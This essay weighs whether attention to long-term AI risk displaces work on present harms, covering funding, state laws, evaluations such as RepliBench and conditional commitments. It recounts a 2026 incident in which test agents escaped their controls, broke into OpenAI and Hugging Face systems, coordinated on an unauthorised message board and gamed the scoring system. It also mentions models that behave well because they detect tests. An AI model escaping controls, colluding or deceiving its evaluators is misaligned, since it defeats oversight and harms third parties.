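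Arvind Narayanan thinks estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, but he no longer believes that attention to this risk distracts from present harms. After Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared, he wrote that he had been wrong about this and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. In his view, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's executive order on AI, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

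The record of American state laws therefore gives little support to the claim that attention to long-term risk displaces laws on present harms. It can't rule out subtler effects, because it doesn't include bills that were never drafted. For example, a legislator's adviser might spend a year on frontier models and never draft a bill on automated benefit decisions. The evidence is also mostly American, and the 2023 summit suggests that displacement may be more likely at international meetings with a short agenda.

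### Money and researchers

Groups that work on present harms continued to raise money after 2023. Grunewald found that the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also studies AI's effects on marginalised groups, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for similar work, well before Humanity AI's $500 million pledge.

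These are a few successful applicants, and their grants might have been larger if nobody had talked about extinction. But the funders' totals suggest that most private money for long-term risk comes from donors who were already committed to the subject. If Dustin Moskovitz stopped funding AI safety, he would probably not give the money to the Algorithmic Justice League. Good Ventures also supports causes such as global health, so the people who lose out to AI safety may be children at risk of malaria rather than people denied loans by an algorithm.

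The claim is more plausible for governments and companies, where one manager may have to divide a fixed budget. Loi and colleagues worry that research on existential risk takes a large share of alignment funding and leaves less for problems such as emotional manipulation. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

For researchers, the best evidence is about who works with whom. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 for AI safety and AI ethics keywords, then had a language model remove irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

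The near-equal totals are limited evidence that safety research hasn't crowded out ethics, because they depend on the choice of conferences. Two of the three specialised conferences focus largely on ethics and social effects, and together they had published 1,473 papers before filtering. The third, on secure and trustworthy machine learning, had published 130. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, which would have brought in more recent work.

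The 83.1% may also overstate the division. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had work matching both sets of keywords. Roytburg and Miller stress that a few people connect the fields, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still about 53%, so most of that dependence comes from the general structure of co-authorship networks.

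A division between fields isn't evidence that one takes resources from the other. To measure that, someone would have to follow individual careers and find out how many people now working on loss of control would otherwise have worked on discrimination. There is no sign in the published grants that accountability groups have lost private money to long-term risk. It is unknown whether they have lost talented people to work on long-term risk or to the salaries AI companies pay.

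### The opposite complaint

Some people who worry about extinction say the reverse, that attention to present harms distracts from extinction risk. They fear that legislators will deal with deepfakes and biased hiring tools and think they have dealt with AI. Researchers might also spend their careers on visible faults in today's models without learning how to control much more capable ones.

Politicians have used present harms as a reason to set long-term ones aside. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he argued that the vetoed bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that could be equally disruptive. The British House of Lords has said that fears for human existence are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues,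 according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

But Newsom also objected that the bill would burden California's companies, and the state adopted a different frontier-model law the following year. The 67 laws on deepfakes and two on frontier models also don't show that one concern displaced the other. Fake sexual images have identifiable victims, and laws against them have few open opponents, so such laws would probably pass whether or not anyone had proposed a law on loss of control.

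Campaigners may prefer to talk about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure, while concern rises when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. Someone who campaigns against AI because of job losses might also support limits on dangerous systems, or might lose interest once the government offers retraining.

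Hoes and Gilardi's design could offer some evidence on this, because one of their groups read only about immediate harms. However, the effect sizes in their article are for the headlines about existential risk, and their result doesn't necessarily hold in reverse.

### Fixed budgets and shared remedies

Whether long-term risks and present harms compete for resources depends on whether attention to one of them increases the total available. Suppose a regulator has £1 million for inspections. It can check a hospital's software for £100,000 or test a new AI model for dangerous capabilities for £400,000. If the budget is fixed, each model test means four fewer hospital checks. But if alarm about advanced AI leads the treasury to double the budget, the regulator can pay for two model tests and 12 hospital checks, two more checks than it could afford before.

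Even when long-term risks and present harms do compete for resources, prioritising one is a mistake only if the other is more serious. Much of the disagreement about distraction is therefore a disagreement about how probable the long-term risks are, and better data on newspaper coverage won't settle it.

Legislative time is harder to expand than a budget, since a session ends on a fixed date. Legislators can partly avoid choosing between long-term risks and present harms by addressing both in one bill. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* describes frontier-model bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah that would also require developers to publish plans for protecting children. Combining the issues could attract more supporters, but each addition gives opponents another reason to vote against the bill.

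Some remedies address both present harms and long-term risks. The Illinois frontier-model bill requires yearly outside audits, and Californian legislators have considered independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Both create demand for auditors independent of the developer and for rules on what they may see. Incident reporting can also help with both. A public register could have connected the Dutch families' complaints years earlier, and it could show when several companies' AI agents have ignored instructions to stop.

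Shared methods don't remove every conflict. An auditor who looks for discrimination needs data about applicants and their outcomes, while one who tests whether a model can help someone make biological weapons needs a biologist and secure access to the model. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased or toxic material from training data, which helps with present harms but may do little about existential risk. However, Roytburg and Miller suggest that methods safety researchers developed for seeing inside a model could help auditors find out why it discriminates.

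Kasirzadeh's idea of an accumulative catastrophe implies that reducing present harms might also reduce long-term risk directly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that damage from existing systems can make other existential risks worse. Loi and colleagues describe one way this could happen, in which rights violations weaken democracies, which then fail to cooperate against a grave threat. Neither work estimates how likely this is.

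## What has turned long-term worries into funded work?

Some institutions would struggle to justify spending money because of an argument about human extinction, but have still funded work that might help prevent it. An accident may have prompted some of them to act. Others could cite a test score, classify the work under a familiar heading such as national security, or choose a measure that would be useful however likely extinction is.

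### After an incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

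Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices working out what had happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. At least one agent refused to join in and called another agent's actions malicious.

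The break-in had a date, a victim, a company at fault and records that investigators could read, all of which the risk of losing control usually lacks. Someone who asks trustees for money after such an event doesn't have to begin with a forecast. Donors may also resemble the voters who reward disaster relief but not preparedness. If so, they would be more willing to give after damage than after a warning.

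Several commitments followed within about three months:

| Funder | Commitment | Announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company | Computing credits of up to $50,000 a grant | 24 August |
| Coefficient Giving | Project Tailwind, with $200,000 to over $200 million for each new safety organisation | 9 September |
| Jan Beckers, through the GTR AI Safety Fund | €50 million over three to seven years | 14 September |
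| Mercor, which supplies experts to train AI models | $5 million for safety research | 15 September |
| Canada and Germany | Up to C$300 million for LawZero, a non-profit AI laboratory | 16 September |
| Nvidia | Computing capacity valued at $250 million over five years | October |

The order of events doesn't prove that the break-in caused any of this. None of these funders appears to have given it as the reason, although some announcements come close to doing so.

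Beckers's announcement has a German and an English version. GTR Foundation's German version, *Deutscher Tech-Investor Jan Beckers stellt 50 Millionen Euro bereit* (2026), mentions the break-in only as one of the reasons that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had given for slowing AI development. The English version, *German Tech Investor Jan Beckers Commits €50 Million to Reduce Risks*, omits that passage. In both, Beckers himself talks about cybersecurity, biosecurity, keeping control of AI and preventing a few people from concentrating power. His foundation had been funding such work since 2023.

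The clearest link comes from LawZero (2026), a recipient, which cited "recent incidents of systems crossing safety boundaries" when it announced the Canadian and German money. But two governments probably need more than two months to agree on C$300 million. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025, more than a year before the break-in, because of evidence that leading models were developing behaviours such as deception and self-preservation, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

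Nvidia said that AI's capabilities and safety "must advance together". CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* mentions disclosures about misbehaving agents alongside the pledge, but the reporter, not Nvidia, put the two together. Nvidia values the gift at $50 million a year. It covers robotics as well as software agents and reaches researchers through British cloud companies that are Nvidia's partners, so the company had ordinary commercial reasons to make it. Thinking Machines Lab had a different reason. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) connects the grants with the company's recent release of two open models.

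The incident may have had more influence on what funders supported. Manifund reports that Mercor's list of topics includes "sandbox escape", in which a model gets out of the sealed environment where developers test it. Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also announced a prize for inspections aimed at the same kind of failure. But researchers had worried about sandbox escape for years, so even this evidence is only suggestive.

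Funding for AI safety was also growing before July. Coefficient Giving says it expanded because transformative AI may arrive soon, and that it changed how it works in early 2025. By May 2026, Muehlhauser was already describing donors with more money than grant-makers could place. Much of the next increase in funding depends on share prices. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) links a possible $40 billion a year in giving to two companies' plans to list on the stock market. If donors give more because their AI shares have made them rich, they would have done so without a break-in.

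Earlier funding made the investigation possible, because without it OpenAI would have had fewer outsiders to call on. Coefficient had helped start Redwood and was still funding it, as Smith (2026) notes in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Stan says Redwood runs on a $36 million grant.

Waiting for incidents is a poor way to find out about some risks. A danger that first appears at full scale gives no warning through smaller incidents, and a company may not disclose an embarrassing failure that nobody outside has noticed. Funders may also spend too much on preventing a repeat of the last accident. After July 2026 it was easier to explain a grant on agents escaping from tests than one on, say, AI systems quietly giving biased advice to ministers.

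### A test score in place of a forecast

An *evaluation* is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Researchers can use one as a stand-in for a long-term risk by testing for an ability that the feared outcome would require. For example, a laboratory can test whether a model can copy itself onto other computers, even though nobody can measure the probability that people will lose control of AI.

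The UK AI Security Institute did this in *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025):

1. The researchers began with the fear that a model might spread beyond its developer's reach and keep itself running.
2. They divided this into four abilities: acquiring resources, getting hold of the model's own files, installing them elsewhere and staying in operation.
3. They wrote 86 tasks to test these abilities and grouped them into 20 families.
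4. They gave the tasks to five leading models. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. With only the hardest tasks, the number fell to nine.

The researchers concluded that none of these models posed a credible threat of self-replication. The models could do many of the tasks involved but had trouble with others, such as passing the identity checks that some companies require.

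Officials can do much more with a test result like this than with a p(doom). They can commission the same test for next year's models, ask why the result rose from nine families to 14, and check whether a safeguard lowers it. A finance ministry can fund testing staff even if it would never choose between risk estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

A score of "more than half" on this measure could describe a model that usually fails. If a model succeeds in 7% of single attempts, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.93<sup>10</sup>, or about 52%. This may be the right measure for a danger where one success is enough, but a minister could easily take the score to mean that the model is reliable. The test also shows what a model can do when asked, and gives little evidence of whether it would try without being asked.

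The July break-in happened during an evaluation, which exposed a further problem. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the agents spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept answers they had cheated to obtain. A high score may therefore show that a model is good at deceiving the examiner. Because of the attack, a test meant to measure a danger also did some damage, so anyone who pays for tests of dangerous abilities should pay for secure places to run them too.

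The main drawback is that funding goes to risks that can be tested. A program can check whether a cyberattack worked, but manipulation is harder to test because the result depends on who is being persuaded and over how many conversations. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, says that Google is the only major developer to track manipulation as a formal capability in its published safety framework, although leading models will often help when asked to persuade someone towards harmful ends. It recommends grants to broaden independent evaluation, which could narrow the gap. Until there is a good test for manipulation, a company can show that it has reduced the risk of cyberattack by 20 points but can't show comparable progress on manipulation.

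The UK institute avoids part of this problem by also funding research that has no score yet, through the Alignment Project. Applicants still have to explain how they'll know whether their methods work on systems that don't exist yet.

### A new name

Relabelling a worry can move it into a part of government that already has money and staff for it. In 2025 the UK and US governments both renamed their AI Safety Institutes, and both changes went beyond the name. The UK's became the AI Security Institute in February, and the US Commerce Department's became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

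| | What entered or gained emphasis | What left or lost emphasis | What happened to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, February 2025 | Crime, including fraud and child sexual abuse images, with a new team shared with the Home Office; closer work with defence | Bias and freedom of speech | It stayed, and the Alignment Project began five months later |
| US, June 2025 | Foreign AI systems and possible hidden access to them; resisting foreign regulation of American companies | The word "safety", and earlier work on labelling AI-generated content | The announcement didn't name it, but the centre later helped with AI Forge's research on control |

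The British government said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ministers dropped bias because they wanted the institute to concentrate on crime and national security, where few voters object to spending. This did not favour long-term risk over present harms, because fraud and child abuse images have victims now.

In the United States, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. His department told the renamed centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A test can meet that standard of evidence by showing that a model helps someone write malicious software, but nobody can demonstrate the most severe form of loss of control before it happens. A later official could cite the phrase to justify stopping work on loss of control.

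Appeals to "sovereignty" similarly helped LawZero get C$300 million, several times the total for Britain's Alignment Project. LawZero wants to build an AI that reasons and answers questions without goals of its own, and to use it as a check on other systems. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, defended the grant mainly as strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity", and Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, mentioned jobs. The money will also pay for computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin, which both governments will have even if Bengio's approach fails or the danger turns out to be small.

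In June 2026, before the break-in, Germany's National Security Council decided to set up an AI institute that would cover both "security", meaning protection from attacks, and "safety". dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse* illustrates safety with a system that shouldn't suggest a horror film when someone asks for a children's film, a much milder problem than loss of control. Officials were also reacting to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that the German government could not at first examine and that had found software flaws unnoticed for decades.

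The drawback of calling a risk a security problem is that officials start looking for an enemy. This works well for bioweapons and stolen models. It works less well when a company's own system causes damage by doing what the company asked, and it doesn't work at all when a benefits office wrongly accuses its own citizens. Security agencies also tend to keep their results secret, so outside researchers may learn less from the work they fund. Choosing a name to please one government can also lead the next government to target the work.

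### Measures that need no agreed probability

Some precautions are worth having whichever forecast turns out to be right, an argument Narayanan and Kapoor make for government policy in general. Incident reporting, audits and better security are the usual examples. People can also agree in advance what they'll do if a system acquires a particular ability.

Incident reports are useful whether people see the July break-in as an ordinary security failure or an early warning of catastrophe, because both groups want to know what went wrong. METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.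 The most thorough investigations would retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

The investigators in August had much less than that. They had six days, and OpenAI could remove information from the report before publication, although they say it removed nothing important beyond what they point out in the text. One reader, commenting on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that America's transport safety board gets after a plane crash, with a law to compel companies once an incident passes a set level of severity. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* makes the same comparison, pointing out that aviation has incident investigators and finance has independent auditors.

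A donor can fund a measure like this by offering a prize. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has one for getting rival AI companies to inspect one another before they deploy new systems, under independent supervision. Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, and has offered another $5 million if other funders give $10 million, so the total could reach $20 million. Persuading the companies to let competitors inspect them may be harder than raising the money.

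Funding for security is the easiest to explain, because a company that keeps criminals from stealing its models protects its business today. The same controls could make it harder for a misbehaving model to escape, though the July agents got past some controls that OpenAI had thought adequate.

A *conditional commitment* is a promise to take a precaution if a defined capability appears. Holden Karnofsky (2024) describes the approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. For instance, a developer could promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer will make sure users can't get that help.

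A sceptic might sign a conditional promise because they think the condition is unlikely to be met. Suppose a company promises to hold back a model for six months if it fails a biological weapons test, and the delay would cost $500 million. A director who thinks the model has a 2% chance of failing expects the promise to cost $10 million. A colleague who puts the chance at 60% expects it to cost $300 million, but thinks a delay would be essential if the model failed. Both can vote for the promise without discussing extinction. But they must agree on the test, the pass mark and the response, and the sceptic may be less cooperative once the model is close to failing.

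Anthropic has acted on such a promise. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help to people trying to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It hadn't established that the model could do this, and the burden was moderate because the release still went ahead. Keeping its promise to stop development altogether would have been a much greater burden, and Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. A company that writes its own conditions can rewrite them when they become burdensome, so a law or a contract would give outsiders more assurance than a pledge.

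### Agreeing on the measure and not on the reason

In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas propose that people worried about near-term AI problems and people worried about long-term ones should look for an "incompletely theorized agreement". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the idea to explain how judges with incompatible theories of law can agree on a ruling without resolving their theoretical differences. Stix and Maas suggest that researchers could likewise work together on selected policies while disagreeing about what matters most.

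A public register of AI incidents would be useful both to a campaigner against biased software and to a researcher who fears loss of control. An insurer could use the data to set prices, and a finance minister might like the register because it is cheap. All four can support it without agreeing on the probability of human extinction, and it would never open if they had to agree on that first.

Researchers seem to have begun cooperating despite their disagreements about long-term risk. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* describes people who fear existential risk joining forces with people who consider it a distraction, because both think AI is developing too fast. More than 1,100 researchers at leading laboratories have signed a petition asking the US government to help slow AI development. The signatories needn't agree on whether the greatest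 danger is a deceptive model, an autonomous weapon or the exploitation of workers.

The agreement lasts only until somebody has to make a choice that depends on their reasons for it. Suppose the register has money to investigate 20 of the 500 reports it gets in a year. The campaigner would start with a system that has wrongly refused benefits to 3,000 people, and the researcher with an agent that briefly disabled its own monitoring and hurt nobody. Their theories matter again because they need one to judge which report is more serious. The petitioners would face the same difficulty if the government asked them what should happen before development speeds up again. One group might want a reliable method of control, and another might want better working conditions and a ban on some military uses.

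The founders of a shared institution can reduce disagreement over priorities by settling part of the division of work at the start, for example by reserving half of the investigations for harm that has already happened. They would still have to agree on the shares, as with Open Philanthropy's split between worldviews.

### Gradual loss of human influence

All of these approaches depend on something definite, such as an event, a score, an adversary or a threshold. Some long-term risks have none of these. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose influence over the future without any AI system rebelling. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes, votes and consent. If AI replaces more of what people contribute, these institutions will have less reason to serve them. Each replacement may be sensible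 on its own, and those who refuse may lose out to competitors.

In 2026, a bank's staff might check every loan its software recommends. By 2030, they might check one in 20 and almost always agree with the software. The software passes its tests, and no hacker or hostile state is involved. An audit of any single loan would probably find nothing wrong. The bank's regulator could measure the share of decisions that people review, and perhaps should, but it would struggle to say whether the danger starts at 50%, 5% or never. Critics can also argue that people have handed over tasks to machines for centuries and used the time for other things.

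Most of the money for work on long-term AI risks comes from donors who were persuaded by the argument for it. The GTR fund lists the concentration of power and AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour among its interests. The Transformative AI Fund's scope includes how to govern society after AI matches human abilities.

Another hard case is a model that behaves well because it has recognised that it is being tested. It would score well, cause no incident and never trigger a conditional commitment, so a funder can't rely on these usual indicators to show that the money is needed. Researchers can still look inside the model for signs that it has recognised the test.

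### Whether a small incident predicts a worse one

People who saw the break-in as a warning have a reasonable case. Many arguments against loss of control rested on some step being implausible, such as agents working together without permission or getting past the barriers around them. Both happened in July 2026. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the episode "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten recalls when sceptics would grant that AI could be dangerous only if someone "magically" obtained enormous computing power, which companies have since obtained by ordinary means.

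Sceptics can answer that the agents seem to have been pursuing a better test result, which is far from trying to stay in power. OpenAI had lowered the agents' safeguards and set them tasks that involved attacking computers. Developers run huge numbers of tests, so a few alarming results are to be expected even if the systems are easy to control in normal use. The step from a stolen file to human extinction is at least as large as the extrapolation from terrorist attacks that titotal warned against.

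Probability theory can show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a trustee thinks there is a 5% chance that very capable AI will prove extremely hard to control. How far the break-in should raise that number depends on how surprising it would have been in each case:

| Chance of such a break-in if AI will be very hard to control | Chance if it won't | The trustee's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
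| 80% | 20% | 17% |
| 80% | 60% | 7% |
| 80% | 80% | 5% |

In the top row, the calculation is (0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2). A trustee who thought such an incident very unlikely in a safe world should become much more worried. One who expected accidents like this whether or not the world was safe has learned almost nothing about control, but may have learned more about OpenAI's security.

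To turn the 17% into a probability of catastrophe, the trustee has to make another guess, about how likely a system that is very hard to control is to cause one. If that chance were one in ten, the trustee's estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.5% to 1.7%. The incident is much better evidence about the next failure of the same kind, so it makes a strong case for better isolation of agents under test and for outside investigators with proper access. It makes a weaker case for any particular estimate of extinction.

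How well the incident predicts future break-ins also depends on how developers respond. If they repair the faults investigators found, a similar break-in becomes less likely. If they repair only the gap these agents used, a few quiet years could follow in which people feel safer while more capable agents find other gaps.
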